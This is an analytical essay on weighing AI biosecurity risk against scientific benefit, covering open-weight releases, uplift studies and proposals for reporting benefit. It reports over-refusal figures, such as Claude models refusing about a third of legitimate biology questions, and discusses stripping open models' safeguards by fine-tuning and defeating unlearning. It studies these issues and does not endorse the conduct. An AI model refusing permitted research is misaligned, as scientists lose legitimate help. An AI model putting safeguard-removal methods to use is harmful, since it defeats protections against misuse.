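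In the bird flu case, Anthropic's investigators reviewed the researcher's exchanges with Claude and estimated that the model had given only limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design. Biologists could assess a random sample of blocked requests in a similar way, judging how much the stronger model would have helped and how much the weaker one did.

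## The open-model case for weighing added risk against benefit

A biologist who can't get an answer from Claude can put the same question to an open-weight model. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download, run and modify the model. Advocates of open weights were discussing added risk and benefit together in 2024, two years before Anthropic promised to weigh them in its risk reports.

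They argue that a hazard score means little by itself. If a model gets 58% on a virology test, a reader who wants to know how much its release adds to the danger must also know what people can get from search engines and from models they have already downloaded. Advocates also want decisions about weights to count benefits that closed models offer only in part or not at all. For a biology laboratory, these might include:

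- privacy, because a hospital can analyse patients' genomes without sending them to another company
- low cost, because several companies can compete to host the same model
- adaptation, because the laboratory can train the model further on its own unpublished results
- independent study, because researchers can examine how the model works and keep a copy that never changes

### The argument in 2024

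Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the argument in detail. Their method for assessing marginal risk covers deliberate misuse, compares open models with both closed models and older technology, and has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
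3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The biology study identified a threat but didn't cover the existing risk, what open models added to it, how easily society could respond or how uncertain the analysis was. Because of these gaps, the study couldn't show that open models had made anyone less safe, though the gaps didn't make it wrong.

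The method doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models made it much easier to produce pictures of a particular person, and the available defences were poor.

They also list five benefits of openness, including faster science and less concentrated markets, but estimate none of them. They acknowledge that their method isn't a complete basis for release decisions, because it has no way of trading benefit against risk and ignores what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed. (Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.)

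That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took up the argument in a report on open weights required by an executive order. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them, and pointed out that these models make AI available to small companies, researchers and non-profits. It described its approach as an analysis of "marginal risks and benefits".

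Only the risk half of "weighing added risk against benefit" was widely adopted. In January 2025, Bengio reported a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be evaluated as marginal risks, but there was no matching consensus on how to evaluate the benefits.

### The evidence on biology in 2024

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the published research on two ways AI might help someone make a biological weapon. A chatbot could provide information and help with planning, or a specialised biological model could help design a more dangerous toxin or pathogen.

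Four studies examined whether chatbots add to biological risk. In the earliest, groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But the study had at most 12 participants and no comparison with people using only the internet. Later studies by the RAND Corporation, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, included that comparison, and neither found a statistically significant advantage from AI. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't publish enough detail for readers to tell whether the result was statistically significant.

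Peppin and colleagues pointed out that turning a specialised model's design into an organism still takes skill, equipment and materials, and that the data for training such models is scarce and expensive. They concluded that AI at the time posed no immediate biological risk, though they thought it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain of events from the intention to cause harm to the release of a pathogen.

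This was a fair summary of limited evidence, though such small studies could easily have missed a real effect. Peppin and colleagues also quote OpenAI's assessment that its o1 model could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Like the 2024 paper on open models, the review had authors with a stake in the question. Several worked for Cohere or Mistral, which both publish model weights.

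### What changed afterwards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks by itself, as High in biological capability as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

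Anthropic and OpenAI made these decisions because they lacked good evidence that their models didn't increase the risk. Peppin and colleagues had asked for good evidence that models did increase it, so the decisions didn't refute them. Much of the disagreement about marginal risk is about which side has to prove its case.

The evidence has since become stronger but is still mixed. It shows clear uplift for novices on computer tasks but not in the laboratory. This makes it harder than in 2024 to argue that a leading model offers nothing beyond a search engine, at least for work that doesn't involve handling cells.

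Existing open models have also become much better. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. OpenAI was already treating its leading models as High in biology when GPT-5.2 came out. A model that anyone can download may therefore have biological skills that closed developers restrict with classifiers.

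That inference isn't certain, because CAISI didn't report testing GLM-5.2's ability in biology. CAISI tested how often the model answered sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models.

### How small additions become a large risk

As open models improve, a new model has to be more dangerous to add noticeably to the risk from those already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, warns that small increases in risk can therefore compound over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable.

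Suppose that the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and that developers may release any open model that raises the current chance by no more than 10%. (These figures are invented.) If every release uses the full allowance, the chance after *n* releases is

0.0001 × 1.1^*n*

If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and each model release raises it by a tenth, it nearly doubles after seven releases. After 25, it is about 1 in 920, almost 11 times its starting level, although every developer can truthfully say that its own model raised the risk by only a tenth.

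Governments or developers could avoid this by comparing every release with what was available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025. But then the most recent developer would be held responsible for risk that earlier developers had created. Tse and colleagues suggest a milder remedy, in which developers periodically review whether the overall trend in capabilities should change the threshold for release.

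A moving baseline shrinks the added benefit of each new model too, so the comparison is fair only if both sides use the same baseline:

added benefit = benefit with the release − benefit without it

added risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Advocates of open models don't always weigh added risk against added benefit. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains why the American developer published the weights of its Inkling models in 2026. It calls safe open-weight models "public goods" and lists benefits of open models in general, but for risk it considers only what Inkling adds to the open models that already exist. Measured the same way, Inkling's benefit might also be small.

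### Weights can't be recalled

The developer of a closed model can correct safeguards that turn out to be too strict or too loose. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters after two months and could tighten them again at any time. A developer that has published a model's weights can stop distributing them, but can't delete the copies other people have. As CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out, an open model that is released because a threshold was badly set spreads worldwide, and people can adapt it for harmful uses such as biological design.

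A developer can open a closed model later but can't undo the release of its weights, which is a good reason to wait when the evidence is uncertain. Thinking Machines and Tse and colleagues both favour releasing models in stages. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026. It gave the model to vetted security partners for testing, then widened access, and published the weights last. Staging gives defenders time to prepare, but the final step is still irreversible.

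Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, because further training on a few harmful examples can undo its tendency to refuse. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues report that researchers have broken leading versions of this technique with as few as ten unrelated training examples.

Leaving hazardous material out of the training data seems to be a longer-lasting safeguard. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on filtered data resist tampering far better and do just as well on unrelated tasks. That result doesn't cover the related biology that a virologist would need. Someone would have to measure how much useful biology the filtering removes, and the developer couldn't restore it for a vetted hospital by changing a setting. Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies. *ABC-Bench*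 recommends blocking help with evading DNA screening for everyone, and offering tiered access to skills such as programming laboratory robots.

The size of leading open models provides some protection against misuse. Even the compressed version of Inkling needs about 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), far more than a home computer has. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, but they point out that one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Hardware costs also reduce the benefit, since a small clinic that can't afford to run a model itself can't use it to keep its data private.

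Bengio and colleagues conclude that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk "in the case of models that are not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues cite this conclusion in a framework for the most capable open models, but leave out the condition that the models not be capable enough to be dangerous.

### Access, and models that exist anyway

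Advocates reply that keeping models closed also harms people, such as the researchers whom trusted access doesn't reach. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that some models could significantly hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept the weights closed. Hazard scores leave out these losses, which is a strong argument against judging a release by hazard alone.

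This argument is weaker for publishing weights in particular. Thinking Machines sells a service that lets customers train a model further while the company keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can cut off access. The company says this kind of service provides most of the benefits of openness. If so, publishing the weights adds only the remaining benefits, such as full privacy, freedom from the company's decisions and access for people it doesn't serve. These may matter a lot to a hospital with strict privacy rules, but they are worth less than the total benefit of open models.

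Advocates also argue that capable open models will exist whatever any one developer decides. By March 2026, other developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's open Qwen models, according to *Two Loops*, a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China.

That is a good reason not to worry much about a release that only matches what people can already download. It doesn't help a developer whose model would be the most capable one available, and it is a poor guide for a government whose rules could affect many developers at once. Two companies planning similar releases could each justify its own release by pointing to the other's.

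### American companies and Chinese open models

The dispute over benefit and security reached Congress in November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had investigated for seven months. Their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor.

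The chairs accept that the benefits are real. They found that companies adopt the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Adoption is useful evidence of benefit because these companies could have bought American models instead. They gain roughly the money they save plus whatever customisation is worth to them.

The security claims are mostly about hacking and dependence on China. The chairs report that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, for a few thousand dollars of computing. They also say an unnamed American developer found the model about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier.

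These claims are hard to weigh against each other because different people gain and lose. A company sees a lower bill within a month, while a cyberattack would probably hurt someone else and may never happen. The China scholar Samm Sacks argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that what matters is who owns and operates the server, not who made the model. That addresses the concern about data going to China, since an American company can run GLM on its own machines, but not the concern about misuse, because an attacker can do the same.

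Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and creating an American open-weight initiative. An American open-weight model would reduce dependence on Beijing, but people could remove its safeguards as easily as a Chinese model's.

None of the report's five main findings is specifically about biology, and the three companies offer lodging, food delivery and coding software. Their experience is weak evidence about medical research. In that field, a cheap model that a hospital can run privately might be worth far more than the money it saves, but its misuse might also do far more harm.

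### Do open developers report biological benefit any better?

Recent documents from Thinking Machines, Reflection and Z.ai suggest that open developers don't take particular care to measure the benefits of openness, even though they rely heavily on those benefits.

| | Thinking Machines, Inkling (July 2026) | Reflection, Beam (November 2026) | Z.ai and Concordia AI, framework (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
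| Biological hazard | tested inside and outside the company; conclusion in words | its own section in the safety chapter | one of several areas with red lines |
| Comparison for added risk | other open-weight models | Kimi K3, another open-weight model | existing tools and closed models |
| Nearest thing to a measure of benefit | general benchmarks and answers to harmless requests | answers to harmless requests | a list of benefits without figures |

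To assess Inkling's marginal risk, Thinking Machines had the research organisation FAR.AI test it for dangerous knowledge, and also trained versions that would comply with harmful requests. Neither exercise showed Inkling giving significantly more help with biological or similar weapons than other open models could. But the model card gives no scores for these tests, so a reader can't check how close the comparison was. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, called the card much shorter than those he had come to expect from American AI companies.

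The card has 24 rows of benchmark results on subjects from coding to audio, and none is specifically about biology. The closest is a general science exam with some biology questions. Thinking Machines also advises against using Inkling in medicine without further training, testing and human oversight. That advice is sensible, but it leaves each hospital to find out for itself whether the model is useful.

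One result in the card, from the FORTRESS safety benchmark, is relevant to lost benefit. FORTRESS includes both dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them, on subjects well beyond biology.

| Model | Weights | Score on dangerous requests | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | open | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 96.0% | 55.1% |
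| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 82.4% | 98.1% |

Fable 5 did best on dangerous requests and by far the worst on harmless ones. Thinking Machines published these figures before Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Inkling on both measures, so a developer doesn't have to publish its weights to avoid over-refusal.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a safety chapter of about 40 pages, longer than many closed developers' treatment of the subject. Reflection compared Beam's biological uplift with Kimi K3's in a study of 20 people and found no statistically significant difference. This is the right kind of comparison for measuring marginal risk, but a study this small could easily have missed an important difference. Beam also complied with 81.5% of harmless requests across all the safety categories, but this figure doesn't measure how much the responses helped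 or what anyone did with them.

CAISI noted that Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards. The framework that the company wrote with Concordia AI in November is more thorough. It opens its analysis with 13 benefits of openness, from privacy to wider participation in AI research, but it quantifies none of them, and none is about medicine or biology.

Tse and colleagues write that developers should weigh the added risk of an open release against its added benefit, but their framework, like closed developers' rules, classifies models by risk. It sorts them into green, yellow and red zones, which determine whether and how a developer should publish the weights. Benefit can count only indirectly, if open models strengthen society's defences, for example by helping people find software flaws. Speeding up cancer research would not change a model's zone.

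Open weights make it easier for other people to measure the benefit, without the obstacles that outside testers encountered when testing Fable 5. A university that wanted to know whether Inkling helps its biologists could download a copy, keep its data private and run a year-long trial without asking Thinking Machines for permission.

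## Proposals for reporting benefit alongside risk

A university can test an open model without a time limit, but for a closed model it depends largely on what the developer chooses to publish. Several proposals would add benefit to what developers publish. They range from printing benefit scores beside risk scores, which takes the least work, to a full assessment by people outside the company, which takes the most.

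### Two sets of scores

One proposal is a public report card for biology. An independent group would put the same questions to every leading model and publish two scores for each. The first would measure how good the model is at civilian biology without interference from safeguards, and the second would measure how well its safeguards work on topics with few civilian uses. The card would also estimate, to the nearest factor of ten, the harm and the good that each dual-use skill could do.

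Most of the questions could be about harmless organisms. A question about growing *Yersinia similis* tests much the same skill as one about the related species that causes plague, but it is less likely to trigger a filter and does no damage if the question leaks.

The scores would be fairly cheap. The Australia Group, which coordinates export controls, lists roughly 90 human and animal pathogens. If each needed questions on a dozen topics, with ten questions per topic, the group would have about 10,800 answers to check. At five minutes each, that is 900 hours, or about half a year's work for one specialist. (The time per answer is a guess.)

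Estimating harm and benefit is much harder. The bacterium that causes anthrax is closely related to *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which farmers use as an insecticide, and growing either takes many of the same skills. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, while the insecticide protects valuable crops. The card would need to show how much the model changes the harm and the benefit. The deaths and the crop protection don't belong on it, because the attacker and the farmers did not use a chatbot.

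OpenAI has already published something close to the two sets of scores, benefit and hazard, for one model. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) covers a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology. The card reports four "beneficial capability" tests, followed by six hazard tests, and compares the model with GPT-5.5 on all ten.

The largest gain among the benefit tests was from 55.8% to 63.2% on Labwork Bench, which covers how changes to a laboratory protocol affect the result. The largest gain among the hazard tests was from 44.1% to 53.3% on TroubleshootingBench. The two tests measure similar skills, so the extra training probably raised possible benefit and hazard together. The model did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on virology questions, which OpenAI hadn't specifically trained it to answer.

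OpenAI trained the model not to refuse advanced biology questions, offers it only to approved organisations and doesn't block its answers in real time. An approved laboratory should therefore get roughly the performance in the tables, whereas most customers of a general model would not.

But these are only test scores. OpenAI sets a level of concern for two of the hazard tests, and the model scores far below both, but no beneficial test has a level at which a score would count as real help to a scientist. OpenAI's safety advisers approved the release because they judged the safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI does not say that the beneficial scores played any part in that decision. Useful tests are also easier to choose for a model built for biologists than for one that people mostly use to write emails and code.

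### Four measures for a safeguard

Test scores alone don't show how much useful work a safeguard prevents. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, proposes measuring the whole route between a user's question and the answer that arrives, including the company's own filter, the model and any filter that someone else adds afterwards. ("Uplift" here means a change in benchmark results, not an improvement in what people can do.) There are four measures:

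- useful accuracy, the share of ordinary biology questions that the user gets a correct answer to
- legitimate requests blocked, the share of legitimate tasks on which any part of the system refuses, edits the answer or adds a warning
- selectivity, the share of dual-use requests that trigger one of these responses minus the share of matching harmless requests that do
- hazardous answers delivered, the share of questions testing hazardous knowledge that the user gets a correct answer to

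Selectivity is the same calculation as the Youden's J in RefusalBench, except that warnings and edits count as well as refusals.

Mahato doesn't combine the four into one score. Instead, one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Options that nothing dominates form the frontier. Here is an invented example:

| Option | Useful accuracy | Legitimate requests blocked | Selectivity | Hazardous answers delivered |
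|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 70% | 0% | 0 points | 65% |
| Light filter | 68% | 5% | 40 points | 30% |
| Strict filter | 50% | 35% | 55 points | 10% |
| Clumsy filter | 60% | 20% | 30 points | 35% |

The light filter does better than the clumsy one on all four measures, so it is the better choice whatever one thinks about the value of research or the danger of weapons. The three options other than the clumsy filter are all on the frontier. Choosing between the light and strict filters means deciding how much useful work to give up for fewer hazardous answers, and the frontier doesn't determine that amount.

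#### What Mahato found

On a set of legitimate biology questions, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%. Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. A hospital using either Claude model could not have reduced the share of these questions that were blocked below about a third by adding a better filter of its own, because that filter can't restore an answer the company has already refused to give.

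Testing a model with and without added filters shows how much each safeguard contributes. Mahato tested six combinations of two models and three filters, and two combinations, both using Claude Opus 4.5, met a criterion set in advance. But without a filter, Opus had already refused all 47 dual-use requests and 21 of the 47 matching harmless ones, a selectivity (the difference between the two refusal rates) of 55.3 percentage points. One filter left that figure unchanged and the other lowered it by 4.3 points. Both filters would have seemed to work well if judged only by the final answers.

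The share of legitimate requests blocked also depends heavily on the choice of questions. The same two combinations blocked 0% and 3.7% of the tasks from LAB-Bench, the collection of practical biology questions, but 45% and 49% of the harmless requests that resembled dual-use ones. A developer could truthfully publish either pair of figures, but a useful report would give both, since a plant geneticist's experience is likely to be closer to the first pair and a toxicologist's to the second.

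#### Limits

The hazard measure is a multiple-choice exam, so it doesn't show whether an answer would help anyone make a weapon. Mahato also tried using AI models to judge how much hazardous detail remained in written answers after a filter had edited them. When one version of an answer had more detail than another, the judges identified the difference correctly 36% to 59% of the time, short of the required 90%.

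Only the first, exploratory study used all four measures. Human reviewers had not yet checked the set of legitimate questions behind the one-third refusal rates, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. The added filters were also experimental, and we may learn little from them about the filters companies use in their products.

Even so, this is probably the most practical proposal for measuring the benefit lost to safeguards. One researcher did the work with public question sets, so a developer with free access to its own models could afford to repeat it for every release. Outsiders could check most of the results by buying ordinary customer access.

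### Extending an existing reporting standard

Readers can make little use of a measurement unless they know how the developer made it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological hazard tests, but none for reporting benefit. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. The criteria cover why a test is relevant to a threat, how the developer built and graded it, which version of the model the developer tested, how the model and people scored, and how the developer interpreted the results.

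Reed and colleagues used this standard to review three 2025 reports. At least one of the reports met 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part, but the write-ups of individual tests usually met far fewer. OpenAI's write-up of ProtocolQA met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and its write-up of some longer questions met 8 of 22. No test write-up in the Claude report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. All three reports came out before the standard did, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving over time.

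Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which made the scores look like steady progress. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests. Anthropic's life-science scores have a similar gap.

McCaslin and colleagues write that it would be relatively easy to extend the standard to areas such as cybersecurity. Extending it to benefit would also be easy, because many of the criteria need only small changes:

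| STREAM criterion for a hazard test | Possible criterion for a test of benefit |
|---|---|
| the threat that the test is relevant to | the research task or health problem that the test is relevant to |
| results that would show a worrying ability, or rule one out | results that would show a useful improvement, or rule one out |
| safeguards active during the test | which customers get a version with those safeguards |
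| human scores, and how the developer recruited the people | scores of working scientists using their usual tools |
| evidence that would have changed the conclusion about risk | evidence that would make the developer withdraw its claim of benefit |

The developer would measure the benefit and write up the results. McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page template for the current standard, so the extra cost would be mostly staff time, plus recruiting scientists for comparison.

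McCaslin and colleagues emphasise that the standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could score well by clearly describing a poor test.

### How drug regulators combine the two sides

Drug regulators decide whether a drug's benefits justify its risks, usually without combining the two into one number. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a table with four rows: the disease, existing treatments, the new drug's benefits, and its risks and ways to manage them. One column gives the evidence and its uncertainties, and another gives the FDA's conclusions and reasons. The FDA then explains its overall judgement in writing. The European Medicines Agency uses a similar table that lists a drug's most important good and bad effects, the results for the drug and the comparison group, and the strength of the evidence.

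The FDA's decision on natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, is a good example of weighing a benefit against a different kind of harm. The drug reduced relapses by about two-thirds in a large trial, but it also caused a rare and often fatal brain infection, which early estimates put at about 1 in 1,000 patients. The makers withdrew it in 2005, months after approval. In 2006, the FDA allowed it back under a programme that restricted who could prescribe and receive it and required doctors to watch for the infection. Relapses and brain infections have no obvious common unit, but the FDA could still decide that some patients should have the drug and explain why.

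The restricted programme resembles trusted access for AI models, except that drug regulators publish a reasoned comparison of what patients gain and risk.

An AI developer could adapt the FDA's four rows to cover a research task, the tools scientists already have, the new model's benefits, and its hazards and safeguards. The row for existing tools would be especially helpful because it would give benefits and hazards the same baseline.

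The comparison with drugs fails in two important ways. Most of a drug's risks fall on patients who have agreed to take it, whereas an epidemic would mostly harm people who had never used the model. The FDA also judges a drug for particular uses, and a frontier model has thousands. The developer could partly address the range of uses by assessing a few important ones, such as protein design by trained biologists, but filling in the table more carefully would not change who bears the risk.

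This would also be the most expensive format. Drug companies pay for the trials, and the FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical application with clinical data. A convincing trial of a model's benefit might need hundreds of people. No US regulator is responsible for checking an AI developer's evidence of benefit and writing the judgement, so at first the developer would probably have to hire someone independent to do it.

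### A committee that studied both

The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is an example of a biological assessment written by people who were not selling an AI model. The Department of Defense requested a study of both benefits and risks, and helped pay for it. The 12 committee members who wrote the report came from universities, government laboratories and companies including Microsoft and Ginkgo Bioworks. Nine outside experts reviewed a draft.

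The committee concentrated on specialised biological tools. On the risk side, it examined three tasks and judged how far AI had improved people's ability to do each:

- Tools could already design toxins, but the threat would probably be local.
- They might predict some features that make an existing pathogen more dangerous, but poor data held them back.
- No available tool could design a new virus from scratch.

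The committee explained how AI could improve disease surveillance and speed up work on vaccines and antibodies. It recommended that the government pay for such work and prepare a partnership with industry for emergencies.

The study covers both risks and benefits, but its summary assesses them differently. For each harmful task, the summary gives a judgement of what current tools can do, but for benefits it mostly describes promising uses and recommends funding, without estimating how much sooner a vaccine might arrive. The committee does suggest that a "risk-benefit assessment may be useful" for decisions about research on dangerous organisms.

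Its main proposal for the future is an "if-then" strategy. The government would watch for new datasets and abilities, and any that reached a set level would trigger a risk assessment and precautions. The same system could easily have triggers for benefit. For example, if a model became good at designing antibodies, health agencies could check whether laboratories working on neglected diseases had access to it. Such triggers would add some practical detail to the monitoring that Lu and Lewis proposed.

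A committee is too slow to judge each release. An executive order called for the study in October 2023, but the study wasn't published until 2025. Later that year, researchers including Brian Hie, who had advised the committee, used AI to design working viruses. Their work shows how quickly a careful assessment can need an update, though it doesn't contradict the committee's conclusion about pandemic threats, because the viruses infect only bacteria and are closely based on a natural one. A committee would be better suited to setting the method, which developers and outside testers could apply to each new model.

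### A paired table for one model

The table below combines the proposals on one page for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Most of the figures come from Anthropic's September report. A dash marks a blank.

| Version and users | Evidence of hazard | Useful skills | Legitimate requests blocked | Effect on people's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version, for testers | biology experts' median rating of its help: 2 out of 4; virology test: 58%, against 22% for experts | – | does not apply | 7 of 9 people in the crop exercise thought the task impossible without it |
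| Mythos 5.1, for vetted users | notable results on both tests related to novel weapons | protocol troubleshooting: 70.2%; protein sequence design: 46.0% | rare on sensitive topics in general | – |
| Fable 5.1, for everyone | same underlying model, with stricter filters | laboratory research: –; health conversations: 66.7% | rate: –; about 85% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5's original filter | – |

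Some figures in the top row may belong in the second, because Anthropic used the helpful-only version for several, but not necessarily all, of its tests on known weapons.

The table's only entry about people's work comes from a hazard exercise and covers a version that customers can't use. The public version, which has the most users, has the fewest entries.

Research & Development World pointed out that Anthropic did not publish the blocking rate, so the company's 85% figure can't be used as that rate.

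Anthropic could quickly fill some of the blanks by running its life-science benchmarks on Fable 5.1 with the filters on and asking biologists to review a random sample of requests. The last column would take longest because it requires trials with working scientists.

The table would also remain useful after an upgrade. Anthropic kept the same division for the 5.2 models, so a reader could compare the two tables to see whether the new model was more useful to the public or only to vetted laboratories, and whether hazard had also risen.

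### Objections and replies

#### Companies would grade their own benefit

A tidy format wouldn't stop a developer from choosing flattering tests. McCaslin and colleagues cite the painkiller Vioxx, whose maker, Merck, obscured data for five years about the drug's danger to patients' hearts. Drug regulators had a formal process for weighing benefit and risk at the time, but they needed honest data to use it.

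Outside testing is the best way to limit the developer's influence over benefit results, and it already exists for hazard. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests that the non-profit ran on an OpenAI model with its biological filters switched off. SecureBio follows published rules on independence and has released some of its findings separately from the developer. A university could test benefit under similar rules, though it would need to leave the filters on to see what customers get. The developer would still have some influence because it would decide who gets early access.

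#### Benefit would become an excuse for risk

If a report contains an impressive estimate of lives saved, executives may use it to justify a release they would otherwise have delayed. A developer could guard against this by keeping its risk threshold fixed and using evidence of benefit only to choose between safeguards that all meet it. In the invented example above, the developer would choose the light filter if it met the threshold, but no amount of benefit would justify choosing it if it didn't.

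A rule against using benefit figures to excuse risks may be hard to keep once the two sets of figures appear together. But leaving out the benefit figures doesn't prevent that excuse either. Anthropic has already concluded that the benefits of its work justify the risks, without publishing an estimate that anyone could dispute. Even a weak estimate would give critics something to check, and might show that the benefit was smaller than the company had suggested.

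#### The two sides have no common unit

Percentages on a biology exam, hours of research and the chance of an epidemic can't simply be added together, but a report doesn't have to add them. Mahato's method can rule out safeguards that are worse in every way, and the FDA can explain a decision about natalizumab without converting relapses into infections.

The objection still applies to difficult choices, where one option is more useful and another is safer. Someone has to decide how much benefit is worth how much risk, and reasonable people will disagree. Companies already make this choice when they decide how strict a filter should be. If they published both the benefit and the risk, other people could see what trade-off they had made.

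#### Data on benefit could help attackers

Useful and dangerous skills overlap, so a detailed account of what a model does well in virology could attract people who want to misuse it. Benchmark scores add little to this risk because developers already publish many of them. A full list of which legitimate requests a filter blocks and which it lets through would be much riskier, because an attacker could use it to work out how to phrase a dangerous request.

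Developers could publish blocking rates for broad fields, such as immunology or plant science, and keep the individual requests private. For sensitive hazard tests, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave the details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement of what it found. For benefit, a similar statement could confirm that the sample of blocked requests was random and that qualified biologists had judged it. Readers would have to trust the independent body, but they wouldn't have to rely on the developer alone.
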